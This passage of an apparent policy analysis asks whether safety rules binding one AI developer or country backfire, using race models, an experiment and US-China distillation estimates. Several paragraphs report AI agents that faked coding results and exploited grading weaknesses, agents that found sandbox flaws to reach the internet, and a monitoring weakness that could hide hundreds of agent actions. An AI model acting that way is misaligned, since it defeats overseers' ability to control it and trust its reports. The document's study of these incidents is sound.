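If the research share falls from 50% to 25%, the ratio x0/x is 2 and its square root is about 1.41. Since T0 is 18 months, exp(γT0) is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. The right-hand side is therefore 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59. The lab's research capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor, so halving the research share delays arrival by only 4.1 months, or 23%.

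Halving research would double the time to 36 months if speed were proportional to compute and compute never grew. Diminishing returns to compute would by themselves bring this down to about 25.5 months, because the half that the lab gives up was less productive than the half it keeps. Growth in compute alone would bring it down to about 23.4 months, because a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips. The formula gives these arrival times for other research shares:

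| Research share | Arrival (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 0 |
| 45% | 18.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 19.3 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 33.1 | 15.1 |

Later cuts cause more delay than early ones. Going from 50% to 45% adds less than three weeks, while going from 10% to 5% adds about five months.

The formula can also give a rough estimate of the delay from OpenAI's monitoring. If the 20% overhead applied to all of a lab's research compute, the share left for research itself would fall from 50% to about 42%, and arrival would move from 18 to about 19 months. This overstates the compute that monitoring uses, because OpenAI monitors only some of its inference, but it leaves out the time engineers spend building the safeguards.

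A pause can also delay the end of development by less than its own length. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan points out that a lab starting a year late could follow the full-speed path, exactly a year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it used half, it would partly catch up. On the same assumptions, a year's pause at the beginning delays the end by a little over five months. A pause near the end delays it by almost the pause's full length, because little time is left for the extra chips to help.

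This assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate whatever the lab does. If investors respond to a slowdown by giving the lab less money, it will have fewer chips later and the delay will be longer. A delay that is small compared with 18 months may still be large compared with the lead, which is how many months the most advanced developer or country is ahead of the next. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months. At the low end of that range, halving research would use up the whole lead.

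### Whether safety work saves time

Safety work may make up for some of the time it takes, either by improving the product or by preventing incidents that would force the developer to stop. A better product could plausibly save time. OpenAI now does more to train its models not to exploit weaknesses in how it grades them, and a coding agent that fakes its results less often is more useful to customers and to OpenAI's own researchers. But OpenAI has not published a measurement of how much time this saves, if any. If a safety measure saves at least as much time as it takes, a developer has good reason to adopt it without a rule. A requirement will usually make more difference when the measure slows the developer down overall.

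Developers can misjudge which safeguards are worthwhile, however, and OpenAI probably did. Before July, its monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. A rule requiring wider coverage might have let staff catch the agents earlier and avoid the shutdown, the two-week pause and the investigation. Experts told Fortune that the investigation probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI would still have had to build the safeguards and pay for the monitoring, but sooner, so the rule could have saved it only the cost of the emergency.

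The September pause is evidence against expecting too much from OpenAI's tighter controls. It came a month after the company announced them, so they had not prevented another interruption. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that let them reach the internet, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

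These repairs may prevent later pauses, though nobody has estimated how many. An incident delays a developer only if the developer stops to deal with it, so one that would have kept training after the Hugging Face attack would have saved much less time by preventing it.

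## How rival companies respond

When a safety rule delays one company, rivals not bound by it might speed up to take the lead, carry on as before, or slow down because the delayed company is less of a threat. Most of the evidence comes from race models. Their predictions differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about who can cause a catastrophe and what a company gains by winning.

### Why competitors cut safety

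In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. More precaution lowers the team's score. Suppose the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the model has an equilibrium (a state in which no team gains by changing only its own choice) where each of n teams chooses a precaution level of 1/n. The risk of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A little more precaution lowers a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but it benefits the team only if the team wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

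This race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. If each of two teams learns only its own capability, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that learns it is weak has to take fewer precautions to have a chance of winning. Even a team with the highest possible capability is then only as careful as every team would be if none knew its capability. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's precaution level equals its lead over the second team, since any more precaution would let that team win.

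"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong et al.) does not study one-sided rules, but its assumptions imply that a weak one can increase the risk of disaster where a strict one would reduce it. Suppose there are two teams, capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a rule, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If a rule forces the leader up to 0.3, the rival can win with a level just under 0.1, and the risk rises to about 90%. If the rule requires 0.5, the rival still wins, but it can do so with a level of almost 0.3, so the risk falls to about 70%. The rival takes more precautions in this case because it wants to avoid a disaster and can still win. It can do this only if it knows how far ahead it is. A company that is unsure would probably take fewer precautions to protect its lead.

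Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drops the assumption that only the winner's system matters. In his model, each company chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Total risk therefore depends only on the least restricted system. A company that is stricter than its laxest rival could loosen its restrictions to match and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk, so in equilibrium all companies choose the same level of restriction. How strict that level can be depends entirely on the company that cares most about winning relative to avoiding a catastrophe.

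In this case, if a rule makes an already cautious company more cautious and its rivals carry on as before, total risk stays the same because the laxest system is no safer. That would seem to strongly support the futility claim, but rivals may change their behavior. Polborn's formula for the number of competitors shows how they would respond if the rule drove one company out of the race.

In his worked example, every company values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If looser restrictions give a moderate advantage, total risk in the safest equilibrium is 6.7% with two companies, 6.1% with three and 2.6% with ten. So if one of three companies leaves, the other two become more reckless and total risk rises from 6.1% to 6.7%, which is a small but true backfire. If one of two companies leaves, the risk disappears because the remaining company has no rival.

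Two competitors are the worst case because each has a good chance of tipping the result by loosening its restrictions a little. In a large field, the same step is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the company that causes it. Polborn's result holds only if no company values winning more than it fears a catastrophe, which seems a mild condition. The decisiveness of a technical advantage matters much more. If it is ten times as great as in the example above, the two-company risk rises from 6.7% to about 42%, even though the companies fear a catastrophe as much as before.

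### When careful companies survive

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use evolutionary game theory, in which companies copy whichever strategy is doing best instead of calculating the best reply. A careful company takes one step per round towards a large final prize. A careless company takes s steps, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than the profits along the way, all the companies do better if everyone is careful than if everyone is careless when

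p > 1 − 1/s.

But careful conduct spreads through the population only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 is the ratio of what a careless company earns to what a careful one earns, before counting the setbacks and the extra speed. Suppose a company is equally likely to face a careful rival or a careless one. A careless company takes the whole prize from a careful rival and shares it equally with a careless one, so it averages three quarters of the prize. A careful company shares the prize equally with a careful rival and gets nothing against a careless one, so it averages one quarter.

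If carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, companies choose to be careful without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, all companies would be better off if everyone were careful, but they end up careless. In this range, a rule that bound only one company would not lead the others to be careful, because they would see that company lose and copy the winners.

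Han and his co-authors think safety rules would do harm when the chance of a setback is below 33%, because the gains from speed exceed the losses from setbacks. But they measure welfare by what the competitors earn. A 30% chance of a setback might be worth taking for a start-up that risks its own money, but the same calculation is of very little use for judging a 30% chance of a catastrophe for people who are not in the race.

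Careful companies have better prospects in a long race, because profits along the way matter more than the final prize. In such a race, Han and colleagues find that a company can sometimes do better by starting out careful and then copying whatever its rival did in the previous round. This strategy holds out against careless companies better than always being careful does when outsiders rarely detect unsafe conduct, but always being careful works better when detection is common. A rival's response to a one-sided rule may therefore depend on how soon it expects the race to end.

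### When one company stops because another does

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to work out why coordination is hard.

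In the model, two companies advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either company is advancing, a disaster may strike at a rate that depends on the more advanced technology. A disaster ends both companies' profits forever. If both stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have already built.

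A company that is level with its rival weighs the proportional gain, which is how fast its profits would grow if it advanced while the rival stood still, against the disaster rate. Suppose another month of progress would raise all the company's future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster. The company then gains by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 4%, it wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops, because stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place and let the rival pull ahead.

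Competition makes companies tolerate more danger by increasing the proportional gain from better technology. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, companies whose market shares do not depend on their technology stop improving it when the disaster rate reaches 0.3 per unit of time. When better technology wins market share, they may continue until the rate reaches 0.8.

If the companies see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past the point where the two rates are equal. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so it loses nothing by stopping first. A rule that makes one company stop earlier has a weaker effect, because the rival keeps going while its own gain exceeds the danger. The rival still stops no later than the point where the two rates are equal.

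This reassuring conclusion depends on an assumption about profits called log-supermodularity, which means that a company's proportional gain from advancing is at least as large when its rival is more advanced. If one company freezes its technology at a low level, the other's motive to continue stays the same or weakens. Fudenberg and Koh consider the assumption fairly mild, and it is plausible where companies compete for market share, because a company that is already well ahead has fewer customers left to win. But it rules out the case in which one company's stopping strengthens the other's motive to advance.

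If the danger depended on both companies' technology and not only on the leader's, a company that stopped racing would make the race safer for its rival, which might then race for longer. This is a conjecture, and it leaves open whether the extra racing would outweigh the safety gained.

The result also changes if a technology stays dangerous after development stops. A company then cannot escape the existing danger by stopping, so it considers only how much danger the next step would add. If the danger is severe but no longer rising, the company has no reason to stop. More background danger prolongs the race, because a company that expects disaster anyway has less to lose.

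A different problem arises when a rival is slow to notice that a company has stopped. Until the rival notices, the company that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If noticing takes too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. In the paper's numerical example, however, a company still benefits from stopping first as long as its rival takes fewer than 15 periods on average to notice, even though an endless race would bring disaster after one period on average. Each company values a future in which both have stopped about 8.5 times as highly as continuing to race, so even a small chance of reaching that future is worth falling somewhat behind.

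Distrust between rivals can keep them from stopping a dangerous race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company thinks its rival might be one that will never stop, whatever the danger. If the companies think this likely enough, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they can stop at the same time, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. If trust is high, a company will stop first, and endless racing between two companies that are willing to stop becomes unlikely.

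When trust is low, faster news can make the problem worse because each company is more tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In the same example, suppose each company sees about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, each company loses too much by waiting for proof, and the two can agree to stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to wait and neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only if news takes less than about 0.6 periods.

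A law that binds one company removes some of these doubts, because its rival can read the law and the bound company cannot quietly start again. But the rival also has to believe that the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know the disaster rate, but in practice the companies may disagree about it. If the regulated company puts the monthly chance of disaster at 4% and its rival puts it at 1%, the rival will carry on for a 3% gain.

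### Three laboratories

With more than two companies, one company's restraint can make the others speed up even if they agree about the danger. Gan's labs share the risk of a catastrophe, but they also compete for a commercial prize. Each lab asks how much danger another month of delay would remove. It slows down until that benefit, measured as the fall in the industry's cumulative hazard if every lab took the extra month, is no larger than a hurdle:

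Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a lab's profits lose by arriving a month later. The contest sensitivity κ is how much a month's head start raises a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize as a share of the whole industry's value.

The first term, Nr, arises because a lab that delays alone makes only its own system safer. It bears the full loss from waiting a month but removes only 1/N of the danger that a delay by every lab would remove, so it requires N times the benefit before it will wait. The second term is what a lab loses by letting the others get ahead. With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, so the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, and the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle is only 0.25% because all the labs wait together and no lab gains on another.

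The prize therefore accounts for most of the hurdle. If the prize went to a random lab instead of favouring the fastest, the labs would cut their research share from 50% to 0.33% without any rule, and total risk would fall from 75% to 12%.

When one lab slows down, its rivals become more likely to win the prize, which affects them in two opposite ways. They now have more to lose in a catastrophe, so each further gain from speed is smaller in proportion to what they already expect. But with three or more labs, each rival also moves closer to an even chance of winning, and that is where a head start makes the most difference. Let Π be the value of the prize and B what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow down too if

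Π/B > N(N − 2),

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. Two labs always slow down together. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, with four more than eight times and with five more than fifteen times. So in a crowded industry, a small act of restraint is more likely to make the others go faster.

Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly 3B, so rivals do not respond to a tiny slowdown, though they do respond to large ones.

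| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Total risk | Total risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab nearly halts, the other two are in effect competing only with each other, and each has about an even chance of winning. By Gan's formulas, their hurdle falls from about 8.3% to about 7.5% a month. This modest change is enough to move them from 50% to 35% research, because the benefit of another month's delay hardly varies over that range.

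With a smaller prize, the rivals would speed up instead. The same formulas imply that if one of three labs drops out, the other two speed up only if the prize is worth less than B. But even then the rule would not backfire in this model. If both rivals raised their research to 95%, the most the model allows, total risk would be about 68%, down from the original 75%, because removing one of three sources of danger lowers risk more than the others' extra speed raises it. A backfire would require something that Gan's model leaves out, such as a rival that is much more dangerous than the lab it replaces.

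Gan and Polborn disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk-taking. In Polborn's model, companies are most reckless when there are two of them, while Gan's labs put 11% of their computing power into research when there are two, 50% when there are three and 95% when there are four. The difference arises partly because Gan holds the industry's danger at any given research share constant as labs join, so each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the danger and ignores a larger part. When he instead fixes the danger per lab, the incentive created by the prize is strongest with three labs and weakens after that, which is closer to Polborn's result.

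A requirement to do more safety research can also make labs race faster. Gan considers a rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, because a month's delay reduces risk by less when development is safer, while the reward for getting ahead is unchanged. The extra safety work still outweighs the extra speed, and total risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. A real lab could hardly respond this strongly, because using 25% for safety and 75% for research would leave no computing power for customers. The labs in the model can do so because their payoff does not include revenue during the race.

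These numbers are illustrative. Gan chooses κ so that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, so the model can show how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, but not that they do. The labs also pick one research share for the whole period, so they cannot react if a rival falls behind. If the risk of racing at full speed is 25%, the hurdle at which labs race is only 1.7% a month. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces a 50% share, because labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specific to a full-speed race, but labs with similar views would have little reason of their own to slow down when a competitor does.

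### What people do in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

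Anyone who won or tied a race could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data did not support the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks also did not predict how they played. The pay-offs may help explain the first result. In a nine-round race between two people who always choose Safe, each earns 59 units. If one of them switches to Unsafe just once, that person wins the prize and, even at the 90% maximum, faces only a 10% chance of a setback, which gives an expected pay-off of about 99 units.

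The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that the planned tests had failed. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among people who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Participants may have been copying their rivals, but the same pattern could also arise if some pairs took more risks than others. In the preregistered type of model, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

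The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both people had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates pointed slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The design also gave people who were behind a special reason to gamble, because only those who won or tied could suffer a setback. In a real race, a company that is behind can still cause a catastrophe.

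Suppose companies do behave like these participants, and a rule makes the leader choose Safe while an unregulated rival moves ahead. The rival sees only safe choices from its competitor, so it has no unsafe conduct to copy. Its lead might make it more careful if it overtook by working faster under reasonable precautions, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to stop cutting corners if that is how it got ahead. The regulated company would now be behind and tempted to gamble, but the rule limits the risks it can take. Other unregulated companies further back would face the same temptation without that limit.

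## How a rival country responds when the leader slows

Chinese AI developers make some of their progress by learning from American ones, so they would have less to learn if the United States slowed its developers. Many people overlook this effect when they assume that China would continue at the same speed until it took the lead. The size of the effect largely determines how much of its lead the United States would lose.

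### How a follower learns from the leader

A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. According to the analysis, besides benefiting from published research and theft, they can use methods that American labs have already shown to work and buy training data a few months later at a much lower price.

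The most disputed channel is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often use it legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models, but the dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. A developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often, as the American think tank CNAS (2026) explains. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described a report by Anthropic on three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, they had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be attempts at distillation.

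How much a rival gains by training on the outputs of the leader's models depends partly on how many outputs it collects and how much computing power it has for the training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The rival may also reproduce the original's capabilities without its safety measures, which would make its systems more dangerous than the leader's.

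Copying alone helps a lab catch up but not overtake. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a lab with little computing power can overtake richer labs only by improving its own algorithms and data faster than they do. But a lab that has caught up by copying needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead than one that is still behind.

### A model of two countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower's progress with one equation. Let G be the gap in capability between the two countries, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Then

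follower's monthly progress = a + δG.

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and diffusion shrinks with it, until the follower has only its own research to rely on. With a constant, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project: the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both are judgments, not measurements.

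Fitting these two figures to the formula gives a δ of about 13%. If the gap starts at 100 units, the follower at first gains nearly 17 units a month, about 13 from diffusion and a little over 3 from its own research. When the gap is down to 50 units, it gains only about 10 a month, and near the end about 3, almost all from its own research. It takes under four months to close the first half of the gap and more than eight to close the second.

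In the full model, where the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models, δ is 10.6% and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The 81% was chosen to fit the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measured, and it changes a lot if those judgments change. In the simpler version, with the 12 months unchanged, the diffusion share is 94% if the follower is four months behind and 58% if it is eight months behind.

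A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead permanently if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario the leader can do this at low speed, because the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the speed the leader could reach at the same capability and date. The leader can stay ahead with about 0.86% of its computing power in research, instead of the 50% it uses when racing. If the leader uses only 0.5%, and puts a quarter of its computing power into safety research, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months. Even if the leader stays ahead, its lead may shrink, which leaves it less time to respond if something goes wrong.

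A leader that is overtaken can also still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan considers a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes it, but the leader then restarts with 64 times the computing power it had at the beginning and reaches that goal first, in month 39.6.

### How much computing power the follower has

The 12 months would be much shorter if the follower had more computing power. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months, even without diffusion. It would take less than six months because the follower would have more computing power than the leader had when it made the same progress.

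China is far behind the United States in AI chip production. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites estimates for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, another think tank. The United States is expected to produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and the Chinese company Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as many. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons to expect this gap to last. American export controls make it expensive for China to manufacture chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

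Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so their share of the computing power in use is higher than their share of production. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Gan assumes that speed rises with the square root of computing power, so Chinese labs would move at a quarter of the American labs' speed, about twice the speed he assumes for the follower. In the case he calculates that is closest to this, the follower catches a halted leader in about nine months instead of 12.

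Smuggled chips are hard to count, so the true ratio could be lower than 16. If the ratio were eight, the catch-up time would be a little over eight months, judging by Gan's other cases. Smuggling therefore shortens the time a leader can safely stop, but that time stays well above the 4.4 months of the equal-power case.

### When slowing the leader raises total risk

Gan also calculates how several rules on the leader would affect total risk if the follower raced at full speed throughout. He assumes the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. In his main version, the danger from both countries ends when either finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its system to protect everyone. In the other version, each country's systems stay dangerous until that country itself finishes.

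The table gives his results in percent. The middle columns split total risk in the main version by whose systems cause the first catastrophe, and they do not always add up to the total because of rounding.

| Rule on the leader | Total risk | From the leader | From the follower | Total risk if both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |
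| Lag on the models used for research | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| Safety share raised to 25%, taken from customers | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |
| 5% research, 25% safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67 | 4 | 64 | 67 |
| 2.5% research, 5% safety | 57 | 24 | 33 | 83 |
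| 0.85% research, 5% safety | 72 | 13 | 59 | 72 |

The risk ceiling and the lag on research models both backfire in the main version. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises total risk from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%. Under the ceiling, the leader's contribution falls by 18 points and the follower's rises by 34, a leakage rate of about 190%, compared with about 140% under the lag.

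Both rules do harm because they slow the leader mainly near the end. At full speed, the second half of the capability scale takes only the last three of 18 months but contains three quarters of the danger. A ceiling on monthly risk has little effect while systems are weak, then slows the leader once they are very capable. The lag also matters more later, because a model a few months old is almost as good as the newest one at first but much worse when progress is fast. While the leader moves slowly through the most dangerous stretch, the follower keeps learning from it and builds systems that are nearly as capable, with less safety research behind them.

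Both rules backfire even though the leader still finishes first. At its closest, the follower is 1.5 months from catching up under the ceiling and 3.9 months under the lag. The harm comes from the extra time the follower spends close behind the leader, at a high level of capability, before the leader finishes.

Compute floors instead fix the shares of computing power for research and safety from the beginning and leave the rest for customers. With 5% for research, the leader finishes in about 33 months instead of 18, but by Gan's formulas about 14 of the 15 extra months fall in the first half of the capability scale, when systems are less dangerous. The follower also learns less during those months because the leader has less to teach it. The follower's contribution still rises from 13% to 31%, but the leader's falls from 67% to 11%.

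Gan acknowledges that some of that benefit comes from spending 25% on safety instead of 5%. But slowing down evenly also helps by itself, since a constant research share of 2.5% lowers total risk to 57% with the safety share still at 5%. A research share of 0.85% slows the leader too much. The follower catches up just as the leader finishes, and total risk is 72% if the safety share stays at 5%.

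An early pause lowers total risk the most, provided that safety research continues. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts total risk to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can safely last longer, because a follower that kept racing would catch up after 12 months. But if development took 36 months at full speed, the best one-sided pause would begin around month 15, not at the very start, and would leave total risk at 49%.

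The backfire result depends heavily on the assumption that one country's success ends the danger from the other. Gan says that he assumes this and does not derive it from the model. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it finishes too, total risk is 99% with or without the ceiling, and the lag lowers it slightly, to 97%. In that case, none of the rules in the table backfires.

The follower's own safety research matters more when both countries must finish. With a floor of 7.7% for research and 25% for safety, Gan finds a total risk of 90% if the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The risk falls to 51% if the follower's safety research is equally productive. It falls to 35% if that research stays half as productive but the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

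These figures are all based on a 75% chance that an unregulated leader causes a catastrophe, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. They are more useful for showing why timing matters than for predicting the effects of an actual rule.

### How far behind China is

Gan's six-month lag is a guess about a future race. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured the gap so far with an index that combines many capability tests. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

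The lag measures how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have reached now. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, how long China would need to reach the current American level is a different and more uncertain question. The answer depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research. This catch-up time matters more for a country considering a pause. In Gan's scenario, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12, so treating the lag as the time available would make a pause look twice as risky as it is.

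Other estimates of the lag are somewhat shorter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper puts its V4 model about three to six months behind the best models. The Council thinks the actual gap may be widening. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek V4 is one of the leading open-weight models, but Epoch AI is comparing open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States.

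Views also change quickly when a strong model appears. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a participant in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* podcast said the American AI community had spent the previous months pulling further ahead but was now a little afraid.

Epoch's figures may understate the American lead because they depend on release dates. ChinaTalk says Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the lead, for a total of about nine. The two-month figure is a personal judgment, but increasing the estimate seems right because a lab can use an unreleased model for its own research.

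### How much copying is worth

It is harder to say how far behind China would be if it couldn't learn from American developers. ChinaTalk relies mainly on another IFP estimate, which starts from America's 16-fold advantage in computing power. Based on how capability has risen with computing power, IFP expects that advantage to give the US a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, from limited evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model, that distillation removes about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

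That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's seven. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that copying explains the difference. If computing power accounted for only ten months, a seven-month lag would leave three for copying to explain. ChinaTalk's author suspects that the benefit of being behind is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. He or she estimates that the lag without any such help would be 13 to 14 months.

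The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models stay a consistent few months behind because it takes a few months to distil an American model and release the result, and that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months. The steady lag is weak evidence for this. In Gan's model, a follower that learns through any kind of diffusion settles at a steady distance behind the leader, and two countries whose research grows at the same rate can also stay a fixed distance apart. Anthropic also attributes China's closeness to distillation, loopholes in export controls and Chinese talent, but it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

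Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, strongly disagrees with such claims. He accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs gives a new model a useful start in learning to reason, but thinks distillation is "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle position. It says copying can greatly improve a model in particular areas, but that the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects and that nobody outside the labs knows how much more copying went undetected.

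The effect probably also differs between Chinese companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill?* argues that large technology companies have plenty of their own data and need distillation much less than independent labs do. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling its models. That part of the argument is now weaker, because ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba, one of the largest, that involved 151 million exchanges with an American model. Alibaba might still make good progress without copying, but it evidently thought the outputs were worth collecting.

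### Restricting research or delaying release

ChinaTalk's analysis uses these estimates to compare two ways of slowing American AI. One restricts what developers can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. The other lets them keep building but makes them hold each new model back longer for testing.

Its author expects restrictions on research to use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it, partly because computing power has diminishing returns. IFP's figures allow a rough check. If 16 times the computing power, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. A rule that halved American labs' computing power would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, and the United States would stay ahead.

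A limit on using AI for research is harder to assess. As AI does more of the research, such a limit could slow American labs by much more than half. Chinese labs would not face it, so they could gain more from automation even with weaker models. The rough check also assumes that China could not suddenly get many more chips.

Delaying release affects China differently. Suppose Chinese labs gain about six months of progress by learning from American models, and American labs hold their models for six months longer. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models may not change much. It might even widen, because American labs can keep developing.

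The simple version of Gan's equation supports this. In it, a follower that learns only from released models settles at a fixed distance behind the newest one. If American labs release every model six months later, the follower eventually settles at that same distance behind the released models, which puts it six months further behind the labs' in-house models. If only half of diffusion comes from released models and the rest comes from theft, conversations and staff who change jobs, the same delay puts the follower three months further behind.

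This takes time. When the delay begins, no new American models appear for a while, and Chinese labs narrow the gap with the old ones. For some months their models might match any that Americans can buy, and the rule would seem to have erased the American lead even though the real lead was growing. The delay would also cost American labs sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

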